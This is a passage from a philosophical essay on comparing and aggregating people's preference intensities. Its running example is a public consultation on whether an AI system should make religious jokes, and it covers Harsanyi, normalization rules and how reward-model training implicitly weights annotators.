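X and Y together prefer B to C, so B ranks above C. If A ranks at least as high as B, then A also ranks above C, and the ranking follows X's preference between A and C over everyone else's. If B ranks above A, the ranking follows Y's preference between those two over everyone else's. Either X or Y is therefore decisive on its own. Repeatedly splitting the decisive group in this way eventually leaves a single participant who decides everything.

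With only two options, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, and majority rule meets all his conditions. But the rescaling step still works. If the 100 participants vote only on A and B and their scales are not comparable, no method that respects this can take the forty's gap of 3 into account.

Methods that use intensity must therefore give something up. Averaging slider ratings assumes that a point means the same thing from everyone, which is an interpersonal comparison. Equal budgets violate the condition about pairs, because what people spend on one option depends on what else is on the ballot. So group decisions don't strictly require interpersonal comparisons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that social choice theorists have refuted the narrow claim that they do, but defends a broader version.

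### Imagining being someone else

The economist John Harsanyi, who wrote about the problem from the 1950s onward, thought that people compare utilities by imagining themselves in each other's position, with the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. To judge how much a religious joke bothers someone who opposes such jokes, an organizer who finds them harmless has to imagine hearing it with that person's beliefs and sensitivities.

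Her preferences between such positions can supply an exchange rate. Suppose she must choose between A and B without knowing whether she will be one of the sixty or one of the forty. If p is her chance of being one of the forty, and one of their units is worth k of the majority's, B gives her a higher expected utility when

p × 3k > (1 − p) × 1

If she would switch from A to B once p passes 25%, her k is 1. If she needs a chance of 40%, her k is one half. With an equal chance of being any of the 100 participants, p is 40%, so she would choose whichever behavior has the larger total at her own exchange rate. (Harsanyi also has a theorem about when a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, which is a separate argument.)

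Philosophers call these extended preferences, because they range over being a particular person in a particular situation. Some doubt that they make sense, because an organizer, for example, knows she can't be one of the participants. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think this worry is mistaken, and compare such preferences to beliefs about who one is. In a well-known example, the philosopher John Perry follows a trail of sugar through a supermarket and then realizes that he is the one spilling it. He learns more than the fact that John Perry is spilling sugar, since he could have known that without stopping to fix the bag. Preferences can concern who one is in the same way, and people often prefer things they know to be impossible, such as never having fallen ill.

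A more serious difficulty is that another organizer may imagine the same positions and arrive at a different exchange rate. Harsanyi replied that people's preferences have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. In his view, if two people seem to disagree about whether an adventurous life with a taste for adventure is better than a quiet life with a taste for quiet, they haven't described the two lives fully enough. Once the descriptions include everything that produces those tastes, he argued, everyone will have the same extended preferences.

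Broome (1998) rejects this argument in *Extended preferences*, saying that it confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Greaves and Lederman explain the objection through Broome's example of Olga, who values understanding more than money, and Neil, who values money more. Olga prefers being an academic with an academic's tastes to being a banker with a banker's tastes. Adding the causes of those tastes to the descriptions changes what she is choosing between, but it doesn't change her actual upbringing, so she still prefers the academic life. Neil, who had a different upbringing, still prefers the banker's life. For the same reason, two organizers who know everything about the 100 participants could disagree about the exchange rate.

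### Combining different people's comparisons

Organizers could respond by collecting many people's extended preferences and combining them, but Greaves and Lederman show elsewhere that this runs into a problem like Arrow's. They argue that even with a good method of combining them, the approach would fail for anyone who thinks a person's life goes better when it satisfies that person's own preferences.

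They describe a case in which Olga and Neil would each be better off, by their own preferences, in situation 1 than in situation 2. Yet everyone agrees that being Olga in situation 2 is better than being Neil in situation 1, and that being Neil in situation 2 is better than being Olga in situation 1. Respecting all of these preferences produces a circle:

| This life | is better than this one | because |
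|---|---|---|
| Olga in situation 1 | Olga in situation 2 | Olga prefers it |
| Olga in situation 2 | Neil in situation 1 | everyone agrees |
| Neil in situation 1 | Neil in situation 2 | Neil prefers it |
| Neil in situation 2 | Olga in situation 1 | everyone agrees |

The circle can arise only if Olga and Neil each disagree with the other's preferences about the other's own life. Being informed and consistent doesn't prevent such disagreement. Olga may think so little of a banker's tastes that, if she had them, she would want them to go unsatisfied. A defender of extended preferences would like to rule this out with a further requirement, that everyone who imagines being Neil accept Neil's own view of what is good for him.

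This leaves a defender three unattractive choices. They can accept such disagreements and give up the idea that a person's own preferences determine what is good for that person. Or they can require rational people's extended preferences to follow the facts about who is better off, but allow them to differ where there is no such fact. Two lives are then comparable only if no two rational people disagree about them. In a group the size of a country, some two rational people will almost always disagree, so almost no lives will be comparable. Finally, they can insist that all rational people have identical extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman object that the account is then circular, because one life is better than another if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

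They suggest two replacements. One compares people by the structure of their rankings, for instance by counting how many places apart two options are. If the list contains only A and B, the two options are one place apart for everybody, so this method reduces to majority rule. Daniel Hausman's version sets each person's best option at 1 and worst at 0. The other treats strength of desire as a basic fact about people, as parents do when they say that one child wants more ice cream than another does, but it gives organizers no method for detecting that fact.

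Broome argues instead that comparisons of well-being are plainly possible, so the failure of extended preferences shows that information about well-being can't come only from people's preferences. Anyone applying his argument to a consultation would need to ask how the jokes affect people as well as what people prefer, and would need some view of which effects are bad.

### Comparison as part of understanding people

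The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1980s that comparing people's preferences is part of working out what those preferences are. An interpreter can only make sense of people's words and actions by assuming that they share most of the interpreter's beliefs and care about many of the same things. When a participant says that a joke about her religion humiliated her, an organizer understands her partly by knowing what humiliates people and how bad it is. On Davidson's view, the organizer is already using her own values as a common standard, and she couldn't attribute preferences to anyone without one. He thought skeptics were therefore wrong to assume that we first find out what each person wants and then look for a way to compare the results.

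This is a good reply to someone who accepts that we know what other people want but treats any comparison between them as groundless. It also explains why comparisons feel so easy in everyday life. The best objection is that interpretation doesn't seem to require a common unit. To understand the participant, the organizer must recognize what the participant wants, what she believes and which outcomes she thinks are worse than others. The organizer could get all of that right and still be unsure whether the participant's feelings are twice as strong as her own, and if Jevons was right, nothing the participant does will ever settle the question. Davidson can answer that a difference isn't real if it has no effect on how we understand anyone, but that is a further philosophical claim that doesn't follow from the need for shared standards.

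His argument also helps less with ratings than with conversation, because an organizer who reads "much better" beside a participant number has barely interpreted the person who gave that rating.

### Choosing between theories that fit the evidence

List agrees with skeptics that the evidence doesn't settle how one person's utility compares with another's, but he doesn't think this rules out comparison. He likens utilities to meanings, using an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but with suitable changes to the translation of other words, it might also mean "undetached rabbit part". Quine argued that nothing the speakers do could settle the question. Translators still choose one of the translations that fit, by relying on conventions and preferring simple theories.

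Similarly, a comparison can be possible even when the evidence underdetermines it, meaning that rival comparisons fit the evidence equally well. List tests this by imagining far better evidence than any survey could collect. Suppose organizers knew everyone's choices between gambles and could also measure a bodily response, such as brain activity, that always rises with the size of a person's gain. If the sixty and the forty showed identical responses to getting their way, most people would conclude that their gains were the same size. Yet a skeptic could multiply the forty's utilities by 10 and still predict every measurement equally well, by also assuming that each unit of their utility produces a tenth of the response.

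Choosing between them requires the additional principle that the same response indicates the same gain in everyone. Some people accept this as a fact about how minds depend on brains. Harsanyi defended it as good scientific method, arguing that it is gratuitous to postulate a hidden difference between two people who are alike in every observable way. A skeptic can answer, in Davidson's words as quoted by List, that there is "no scientific reason to postulate anything at all". List thinks the principle can settle the choice even if it isn't literally true, much as translators assume that another English speaker means "rabbit" by "rabbit".

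List's other way to break the tie, which needs no bodily measurements, is to stipulate that a move between two particular situations is worth the same to everyone, and then use gambles to measure other gains against it. Suppose organizers choose the move from having no access to the AI system for a year to having full access. If each of the sixty would accept at most a 1% risk of losing access to get their way on the jokes, and each of the forty would accept up to 3%, the forty's gaps are three times as large and B wins by 120 to 60. If the forty would accept only 1.2%, A wins by 60 to 48. List acknowledges that the stipulation is a moral assumption, not an observation.

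The analogy with translation is weakest where a consultation most needs it. Speakers of a language mostly want to understand each other, so a long-standing convention serves them all. The sixty and the forty have opposite interests in the exchange rate between their utilities, because it decides who wins. Simplicity may not settle the matter either, since two equally simple principles can favor different options. Suppose the forty's heart rates rise three times as much as the sixty's when they get their way, while their slider ratings move only 1.2 times as far. If equal rises in heart rate count as equal gains, B wins by 120 to 60. If equal slider movements count as equal gains, A wins by 60 to 48.

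### When a rough comparison is enough

None of these replies settles the exact exchange rate, but organizers often don't need it. In the running example, B has the larger total whenever k is above one half. Someone who is sure that the minority's units are worth at least 0.6 of the majority's can therefore conclude that B has the larger total, even with no idea whether the true figure is 0.7 or 5.

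Sen developed this idea as partial comparability. Organizers specify a range of exchange rates they consider reasonable, rather than a single rate, and rank one option above another only if its total is larger at every rate in the range. If the range includes every positive rate, an option ranks higher only when it makes some people better off and nobody worse off, which is the Pareto criterion. Narrowing the range lets organizers rank more options, and a single rate lets them rank all of them. In Sen's example, the burning of Rome, one can judge that Nero gained less than the other Romans lost without knowing exactly how his feelings compare with theirs.

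The price is that some questions have no answer. If the reasonable rates run from 0.3 to 2, B has the larger total at some of them and A at others, and the method doesn't rank the two. How narrow the range has to be depends on the size of the measured gaps:

| Minority's gap, in its own units | B has the larger total if k is above |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.10 |

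A skeptic who thinks comparisons are meaningless will reject a range of rates as firmly as a single rate. Someone who thinks comparisons are value judgments has more reason to accept a range, since people with different values might all agree that k is above one half, while very few would agree that it is exactly 0.8. Organizers could publish the threshold beside the result and let readers judge whether the true rate probably falls on the other side.

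Differences between individuals matter less here than they may seem to. So far, everyone in a group has had the same unit. Suppose instead that each of the 100 participants has a different one. B still has the larger total if every participant's unit is less than twice as large as any other's. Even much larger differences usually cancel out, because only the average unit in each group affects the totals. If each participant's unit were independently 0.1 or 1.9 on a common scale, with equal probability, A would have the larger total in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

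The result may be wrong if people on one side of the disagreement consistently use higher numbers than those on the other for the same strength of preference. Religious participants might, for example, use strong words more readily than secular participants do. Organizers can check for this by having both groups rate responses on subjects where they have no reason to disagree, such as cooking or travel. If the forty mark gaps on those subjects more than twice as large as the sixty do, their 3s on the jokes may reflect how they use the scale, and correcting for this would give A the larger total. But people who mark larger gaps on every subject may also care more about everything.

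## Which common scale should be used if comparisons cannot be observed?

A range of exchange rates leaves some questions unanswered, but a developer still has to choose what the AI system does. Adding up the 100 participants' ratings requires a single rate, whether or not there is evidence for it. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem shows how much depends on that choice.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem is about gambles over options, such as a 30% chance of behavior A and a 70% chance of B. It assumes that expected utility describes each person's choices between gambles, and society's choices too. A Pareto condition links the two. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society, and if some people prefer the first gamble and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus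 a constant that affects no choice:

U = w_1 × u_1 + w_2 × u_2 + … + w_n × u_n

To see why, we can describe each gamble by a list of the 100 participants' expected utilities. Society is indifferent between gambles with the same list, so its utility depends only on the list. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, the list for the coin toss lies halfway between the two original lists. Because society also follows expected utility, its utility for the coin toss lies halfway between its utilities for the two gambles. This can hold for every pair of gambles only if an extra unit of one person's utility always adds the same amount, called that person's weight, to society's utility.

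The Pareto condition makes every weight positive but doesn't determine how large each one is. B wins if all 100 participants have a weight of 1, and A wins if the minority's weights are 0.4, but both sets of weights satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. Doubling a person's utility numbers and halving their weight doesn't change the result, so choosing a common scale and choosing weights are the same decision.

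Harsanyi saw the theorem as support for utilitarianism. Sen objected that its utilities represent only choices between gambles, so a weighted sum of them need not be a sum of well-being. On either view, the weights have to come from outside the theorem.

### Five rules

Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to set the weights:

| Rule | How it sets each person's scale |
|---|---|
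| Equal range | The best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0 |
| Equal variance | The average squared distance from the person's own mean is 1 |
| Equal total | The worst option gets 0, and the person's utilities add up to 1 |
| Equal credits | The squares of the person's votes add up to the same budget for everyone |
| Just-noticeable differences | The smallest improvement the person can notice counts as 1 |

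The first four rules remove any difference in how much people care overall. Someone who barely prefers one option to another is put on the same scale as someone who cares intensely, although someone who is completely indifferent has no influence. For example, under equal range, a participant who rates one response 71 and the rest 70 has as much influence as one who rates the same response 100 and the rest 0.

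*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) distinguishes three claims one could make for such a rule. The rule might describe how people's utilities really compare, it might be a fair way to combine preferences even if some people care more, or it might provide a scale when there is no fact about how utilities compare. An argument for one claim may not support the others. For example, evidence that some people feel things more deeply would count against equal range as a description, but not necessarily as a fair procedure.

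### Four options

The choice of rule can change the winner even when nobody disputes the ratings. Suppose a different hundred people consider four responses to a request for religious jokes. A makes the jokes, B declines, C makes the same jokes in slightly different words, and D is irrelevant. For 52 people, the utilities of A, B, C and D are 10, 0, 10 and 0. For the other 48, they are 0, 10, 0 and 0. Each person's utilities are in their own arbitrary units.

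| Rule | Scale for each of the 52 | Scale for each of the 48 | Totals for A and B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 52 and 48 | A or C |
| Equal variance | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2.31, 0, 0 | 104 and 111 | B |
| Equal total | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 26 and 48 | B |
| Equal credits | 5, −5, 5, −5 | −2.9, 8.7, −2.9, −2.9 | 121 and 156 | B |

The equal-variance numbers come from dividing each gap by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. For the 52, the mean is 5 and every option is 5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 5 and a gap of 10 becomes 2. For the 48, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so a gap of 10 becomes 2.31. The table sets each person's worst option at 0 under this rule, which doesn't affect the result. Counting just-noticeable differences gives no answer here unless we know the smallest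 difference each person can notice.

The list of options matters as much as the rule. With only A and B, everyone has one good option and one bad one, and all four rules in the table pick A by 52 to 48 or the equivalent. Under equal variance, removing either C or D also makes A win. So adding both a reworded copy of the majority's favorite and a reply that nobody wants can make the minority's favorite win.

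Under equal range, those additions don't change the result, but others can. Suppose the list contains A, B and a viciously insulting joke, which the 52 rate at −10 and the 48 rate at 0. The range for each of the 52 is now 20, so their gap between A and B shrinks to one half. B wins by 74 to 52, although nobody would choose the joke. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that this kind of problem is general, because no normalization that respects unanimous preferences is independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying, unless it makes one person a dictator.

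### Equal range

Equal range sets each participant's worst option at 0 and best at 1, on the view that everyone's move from worst to best should count the same. No participant can then shift the comparison between two options by more than 1. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens formally defended the rule in 1999, under the name relative utilitarianism. They weakened Arrow's conditions, applied them to gambles, and proved that the only rule that satisfies them is adding up utilities scaled from 0 to 1.

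Arrow's condition about pairs changes most. In their version, removing an option must not affect the ranking of the others if everyone considers it as good as some gamble among them. C is such an option, because all 100 people consider it as good as A. Equal range satisfies this condition, since such an option can't be better than anyone's best or worse than anyone's worst of the others. Equal variance violates it, because removing C changes the winner from B to A.

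Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends equal range without appealing to fairness. He starts from the theory that a person's well-being consists entirely in how far their preferences are satisfied. On this theory, two people who each get their worst outcome are equally badly off, because neither has any preferences satisfied. To claim that one is worse off, we would have to consider something other than preference satisfaction, such as how unhappy each person feels.

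He supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose Jill and Ira are both at the bottom of their rankings, and someone claims that Jill is worse off. Jill's preferences then change to match Ira's exactly, and she stays at the bottom. She must now be as well off as Ira, so if the claim was right, her well-being has risen. But none of her preferences were satisfied before or after the change, so her well-being has also stayed the same. To avoid this contradiction, one has to accept that Jill and Ira were equally well off from the start. A parallel argument applies at the top.

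Hausman thinks the equal-range rule gives implausible results, since people at the same point in their rankings often don't seem equally well off. For instance, someone who can imagine greater bliss has a higher top to their ranking, so the rule counts them as worse off than others in the same circumstances. Because equal range is the only comparison the preference theory permits, he takes these results as a reason to reject the theory rather than to recommend the rule. Anyone who cites him in support of equal range has to explain why they accept results he finds implausible.

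Weintraub (1996) replies that his arguments for the rule fail. She adds that if a theory of well-being must allow ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories also have difficulty meeting that requirement.

Even if Hausman is right, his argument doesn't support scaling each participant's ratings so that the best response on a list gets 1 and the worst gets 0. His scale runs from the worst to the best of everything a person has conceived of, and it exists only if the person's utilities have an upper and a lower limit. On that scale, the gap between a good religious joke and a polite refusal would be tiny for nearly everyone but could still be a thousand times larger for one participant than for another.

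Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mainly object that equal range ignores everything between the extremes. Most of their article concerns a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct and needs to compare the stakes under each. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Under equal range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as those ten billion lives are on the first, so Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

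Something similar can happen with participants. Suppose one participant sorts 20 responses into ten acceptable and ten unacceptable, and sees no difference within either group. Another loves one response, hates one, and places the other 18 between 0.45 and 0.55. If the choice is between two of those 18, the first participant may rate them 1 apart, while the second can rate them at most 0.1 apart. It would then take at least ten people like the second to match one like the first. Scaling each person's ratings to equal variance reduces that ratio to about three.

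### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle they call equal say, which requires that no theory or person gain influence simply from how its utilities are scaled. They define this principle precisely in two ways.

The first argument starts from the fact that someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence. A person's distance from indifference can therefore measure their influence. In the four-option example, the closest indifferent position to (10, 0, 10, 0) is 5 for every option. The straight-line distance is the square root of 25 + 25 + 25 + 25, or 10. For (0, 10, 0, 0), the closest indifferent position is 2.5 for every option, and the distance is 8.66. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving everyone the same distance also gives them the same variance.

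The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. The same reasoning leads to equal range if distance means the largest difference on any one option, and to equalizing people's average distance from their own median if it means the sum of the differences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they concede that this reason isn't conclusive.

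Their second argument adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides the result when nothing is known about the other votes. They ask how much a tiny increase in a person's weight would improve the decision by that person's own standards. The chance that the increase reverses the order of two options is proportional to the gap between the person's scores for them, and the benefit of reversing it equals that gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared. The sum of the squared gaps over all pairs of options is a multiple of the variance of the person's scores, so everyone gets the same expected improvement only if everyone's scores have the same variance.

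In the four-option example, the 52 have a gap of 10 on four of the six pairs and the 48 on three. Without rescaling, each of the 52 would have a third more influence than each of the 48. This imbalance is the best defense of the rule's verdict for B, because if the response were chosen at random, the 52 would be happy half the time and the 48 only a quarter of the time.

But the defense treats A and C as two separate ways for the 52 to get what they want. If they are really one response in two wordings, the 52 lose because the organizers listed their favorite twice. Variance depends on which options are included and how much each one counts, and in a public consultation the organizers decide both. I think this is the strongest objection to equal variance.

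Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose setting the scale once, over all the choices a decision-maker might face, with each choice weighted by how likely it seems before any evidence comes in. Adding a reworded joke to one list would then hardly affect the scale. They also show that setting the scale separately for each list can rank responses in a cycle. Suppose 40 people have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for three responses X, Y and Z, another 30 have 2, 0 and 1, and the remaining 30 have 1, 2 and 0. With only two responses on a list, every such rule reduces to a majority vote, so Y beats X by 70 to 30, Z beats Y by 70 to 30, and X beats Z by 60 to 40.

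The broader scale is hard to use because organizers would need to know where each response falls among all the responses a person might ever have to judge. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want a standard for what is right, but a consultation also needs a procedure for finding it. The nearest practical substitute is to set each participant's scale over the whole questionnaire instead of question by question, which at least keeps the information that a participant cares more about medicines than about jokes.

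### Equal totals and equal credits

Sen described the equal-total rule in 1970 to show that the equal-range rule is not uniquely fair, since other rules treat people just as symmetrically. The equal-total rule is appealing because it gives everyone the same amount of support to distribute, as when participants divide 100 points among the options and give none to the worst.

The rule's weakness is that it gives hatred less weight than love. A participant who loves one of four responses and is indifferent between the others gets scores of 1, 0, 0, 0. One who hates one response and likes the other three equally gets 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0. The second participant has a third of the first one's influence over the response they feel strongly about, which is a serious fault in a consultation meant to find out what people can't tolerate. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned a mirror-image rule, which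 equalizes the distance between a person's best option and their average, but it gives the person who hates one response three times the influence of the person who loves one.

Equal credits have a different justification. Organizers don't have to claim anything about people's minds, because each person decides how to spend their credits. But an equal budget still sets a common scale. Suppose participants can vote for or against each option, and the credits spent on an option equal the square of the votes cast on it. Someone who casts 7 votes each for A and C and none for B and D spends 98 credits. Casting 3.5 votes each for A and C and 3.5 each against B and D produces the same gaps for 49 credits. A participant who wants the most influence will therefore center their votes on zero, and an equal budget then amounts to equal variance.

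The same holds for a ballot of yes-or-no issues if the options are whole packages of decisions. A participant with gaps of 3 on jokes and 1 on medicines values the four possible packages at 0, 1, 3 and 4. The variance is 2.5, a quarter of the sum of the squared gaps, so equal credits again equalize the variance. The range is 4, the sum of the gaps, so dividing 100 points in proportion to the gaps equalizes the range. Choosing between credits and points therefore also means choosing whether equal say is equal variance or equal range, at least if people vote in proportion to how much they care.

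The most serious objection is still that an equal budget is not an equal stake.

### Counting noticeable differences

The remaining rule is meant to preserve differences in how much people care overall. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive should count the same for everyone. Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference by a threshold, usually the difference that people detect correctly 75% of the time. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) uses just-noticeable differences to measure utility. A coffee drinker may not notice one extra grain of sugar but will notice many, and the number of noticeable steps between two cups shows how far apart the cups are for that person.

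Argenziano and Gilboa illustrate the moral appeal of counting noticeable differences with two colleagues who both want the only reserved parking space beside their building. One uses a wheelchair, and the other can walk. Two steps at the entrance make no noticeable difference to the colleague who can walk but a large one to the wheelchair user, so this method gives the space to the wheelchair user.

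They also derive the rule from a condition they call Consistency. When a change affects only one person's share of goods, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does, and should be indifferent if that person can't tell the difference. A change at the threshold of either the wheelchair user or the other colleague must therefore also be at society's threshold. Since one just-noticeable step for either of them moves society's utility by the same amount, each person's weight is 1 divided by their just-noticeable difference.

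Consistency makes sense for parking spaces and other goods that go to one person at a time. It is less convincing for a rule about religious jokes that applies to every user, because no change to the rule affects only one participant. Consistency suits personalized AI systems better.

Argenziano and Gilboa themselves raise the hardest case for the principle. If a connoisseur and a novice have to share a fine wine and an ordinary one, the connoisseur gets the fine wine because she notices many more differences between the two. But she probably developed that ability by drinking good wine, so the better bottle goes to the person who has already had more of it. They suggest that a model covering several periods might give the novice the better bottle so that he can learn. In a consultation on AI, a professional editor may notice 20 differences between two poems where another reader notices two,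 yet care no more than that reader about which poem the system writes.

### Weights in AI training data

AI developers also set weights, often without calling them weights. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* divides each annotator's stated sums by the standard deviation of that annotator's sums before pooling them. The paper justifies this with a theorem that multiplying all of a reward function's values by one positive constant does not change the preference it represents. The theorem is true of a single preference. The scaling also suits the paper's stated aim of learning what the developer wants, because for that purpose the five annotators all measure the same thing, and differences in the size of their sums are only differences in measurement.

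When the people giving the sums are participants with interests of their own, dividing by each person's standard deviation multiplies different people's utilities by different constants, which can change the winner. Suppose each of the 60 participants who want the religious jokes would pay $1 for them and $3 for full answers about medicines. Each of the 40 opponents would pay $0.30 to stop the jokes and $0.10 for referrals to a doctor. The unadjusted totals favor the jokes, $60 to $12. But the supporters' sums are ten times as spread out as the opponents', so dividing by the standard deviation makes each opponent's dollar count ten times as much as a supporter's, and the jokes lose 120 to 60.

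Either result might be right, depending on why the opponents name small sums. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects an injustice if they have less money, but turns a mild dislike into a veto if they don't much mind either outcome. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Using the raw numbers is also a choice of scale. Unscaled dollar sums favor the wealthy. Argenziano and Gilboa find that competitive markets do too, since under certain assumptions they maximize a sum of utilities weighted by each person's wealth. In an average of raw slider ratings, a participant whose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points has three times the influence of one whose ratings have a standard deviation of 10. Rescaling their ratings to equal variance would give them equal influence.

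Pooled comparisons also set weights in a less visible way, through the number of answers each person gives. If a developer trained a reward model on every ranking from an exercise in which people reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, the most active participants would count four times as much as the least active.

A common scale can also come from how consistently people choose, because their choices reveal only the gap between two options multiplied by the person's sensitivity, β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses the better option 75% of the time when the gap is about 1.1/β. If this gap is taken as the just-noticeable difference, doubling a person's sensitivity halves it. When people waver a lot, ordinary reward modeling in effect adds up each person's gap multiplied by their sensitivity, which comes close to Edgeworth's rule.

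If all 100 participants from the running example have a sensitivity of 0.1, A wins 48.5% of comparisons and the reward model scores B higher. If the 40 opponents of the jokes are reading in a second language and their sensitivity falls to 0.04, A wins 50.3% and the reward model scores A higher, although nobody cares any less than before. Giving everyone the same number of comparisons would remove the extra weight of the most active participants, but these 40 people would still count for less because they choose less consistently.

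## Should people who care more have more say over AI behavior?

Suppose the organizers have settled on a common scale and that, on this scale, each of the forty people who want the AI system to decline religious jokes (behavior B) cares three times as much as each of the sixty who want it to make them (behavior A). To conclude that the forty should win, the organizers must also assume that a fair decision maximizes total utility, an assumption many philosophers reject.

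### Lukewarm majorities

The main reason to count intensity is that majority rule lets people who hardly care impose large losses on people who care a lot. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) imagine a town voting on whether to build a park. The park is worth $100 each to 10,000 residents, while the other 11,000 would each be $2 worse off. The majority blocks it, and the town loses a net benefit of $978,000. Posner and Weyl had founded a company to commercialize quadratic voting, which gave them a financial interest in the problem, but the example doesn't depend on their solution.

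Majority rule can leave everyone worse off even if people who lose one vote win others, as its defenders often say they will. This can happen when each decision does more harm than good. Suppose two groups gain 100 units each from every decision and a third loses 300. After three decisions, with a different group losing each time, every group is 100 units worse off, although a majority gained from each decision.

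The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed this problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote his remark that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care equally "might find it intolerable" for a bare majority with a slight preference to defeat a minority with a very strong one. Dahl doubted that "anyone would advocate the Rule for every situation".

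Dahl also doubted that a voting rule could solve the problem. According to Casella and Sanchez, this was because intensity is hard to observe, it is hard to decide when a minority should prevail, and American constitutional rules have other aims. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, student notes on the book, he considered judicial review and equal state representation in the Senate, and concluded that neither solved the problem. The Senate, for example, gives residents of small states extra weight on every issue, including those they hardly care about.

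Dahl thought that agreement on basic values does more to protect minorities, because it rules out the worst options before anyone votes. In a consultation on AI, the organizers usually choose which responses participants see, so participants get this protection only if the organizers agree with them about which responses are unacceptable.

Kendall and Carey describe a smaller case, in which two couples are deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Three of the four have only mild preferences, but Mr. Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Letting him have his way seems fair and is least likely to cause a quarrel. These are separate reasons, and the second favors whoever would make the most trouble if overruled. Kendall and Carey deny that intense preferences should prevail just because they are intense, because if Mr. Smith were exhausted every week, his friends would never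 get to play bridge.

### Equal votes and equal standing

*Five to Four* (Waldron, 2014) lists three common defenses of majority decisions: they are efficient, they tend to reach the best answer, and they respect political equality. The appeal to equality is the most direct objection to counting intensity. An equal vote expresses the idea that everyone has the same standing to make the rules they live under, and someone whose view on religious jokes counts a third as much as another person's seems to lack that standing.

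A utilitarian can answer that counting intensity also treats people equally, because a unit of loss counts the same whoever suffers it. The forty have more influence only because they have more to lose, and the result would be the same if they traded places with people on the other side.

A procedure can ignore who people are and still give them unequal power. In ancient Sparta, the assembly voted by shouting, and judges shut in a nearby house decided which shout was louder without seeing the crowd. Posner and Weyl point out that voting by acclamation lets an intense minority drown out a hesitant majority. Voting this way must also have given less say to people with weak voices.

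Giving participants equal credits is easier to defend than using raw slider ratings, because a participant who has little say over the jokes has saved credits for other questions. With raw ratings, a calm person who marks small gaps on every question has less influence on all of them. But if differences in how much people care overall are to count, some participants must have more total influence than others.

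### Expensive tastes and the utility monster

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked whether a person who deliberately develops a taste for champagne should receive more money so that he can be as satisfied as people who are happy with beer. Most people think he should not. Similarly, a participant might train himself to find any informal phrase unbearable. If stronger preferences count for more, he gains influence over how the AI system talks to everyone, while people who have taught themselves to be tolerant lose influence.

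Organizers could discount the preferences that people chose to develop, but they rarely know how a preference arose. Religious convictions are also hard to classify, because believers usually didn't choose their upbringing but don't regard their faith as a misfortune for which others should compensate them. Anyone who wants to discount expensive tastes has to decide whether to discount distress at religious jokes too.

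Robert Nozick took the objection to an extreme in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a "utility monster", which gains more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. In the running example, a utility monster who joined the supporters of the jokes would need a gap of only 61 units to change the outcome. The supporters' total would rise from 60 to 121, exceeding the forty's total of 120.

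One reply is that nobody is a utility monster, and that a rule can be right for real people even if it fails for imaginary ones. But a consultation can still receive answers that look like a utility monster's, and a fixed budget would limit a real monster as much as someone pretending to be one.

Adding up utilities can also fail to protect a minority with strong preferences if the majority is large enough. If the jokes had 121 supporters instead of 60, they would win by 121 units to 120, although each of the forty would lose as much as before. This matters for AI systems with very large numbers of users, where a gain of 0.001 units for each of 100 million people adds up to 100,000 units and outweighs a loss of 3 units for each of 33,000 others.

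### Preferences about how others should live

The forty might dislike seeing religious jokes themselves, or they might object to the AI system making them for anyone. Dworkin called the first kind of preference personal and the second external. He argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because whether a person gets what they want then depends partly on what others think they should have.

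Suppose that 1 of each opponent's 3 units concerns the jokes they would see and the other 2 concern jokes made for other people. If the supporters' preferences are all personal, excluding external preferences reduces the opponents' total from 120 to 40, and the supporters outweigh them by 60 to 40. Organizers could measure how much of each preference is personal by asking participants separately about responses to them and responses to other users.

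However, excluding every external preference would remove much of what a public consultation is about. People want AI systems to treat children carefully even if they have no children, and to avoid helping stalkers even if nobody is stalking them. A believer might also say that widespread mockery changes how her neighbors treat her, in which case her preference about other users' jokes is partly personal.

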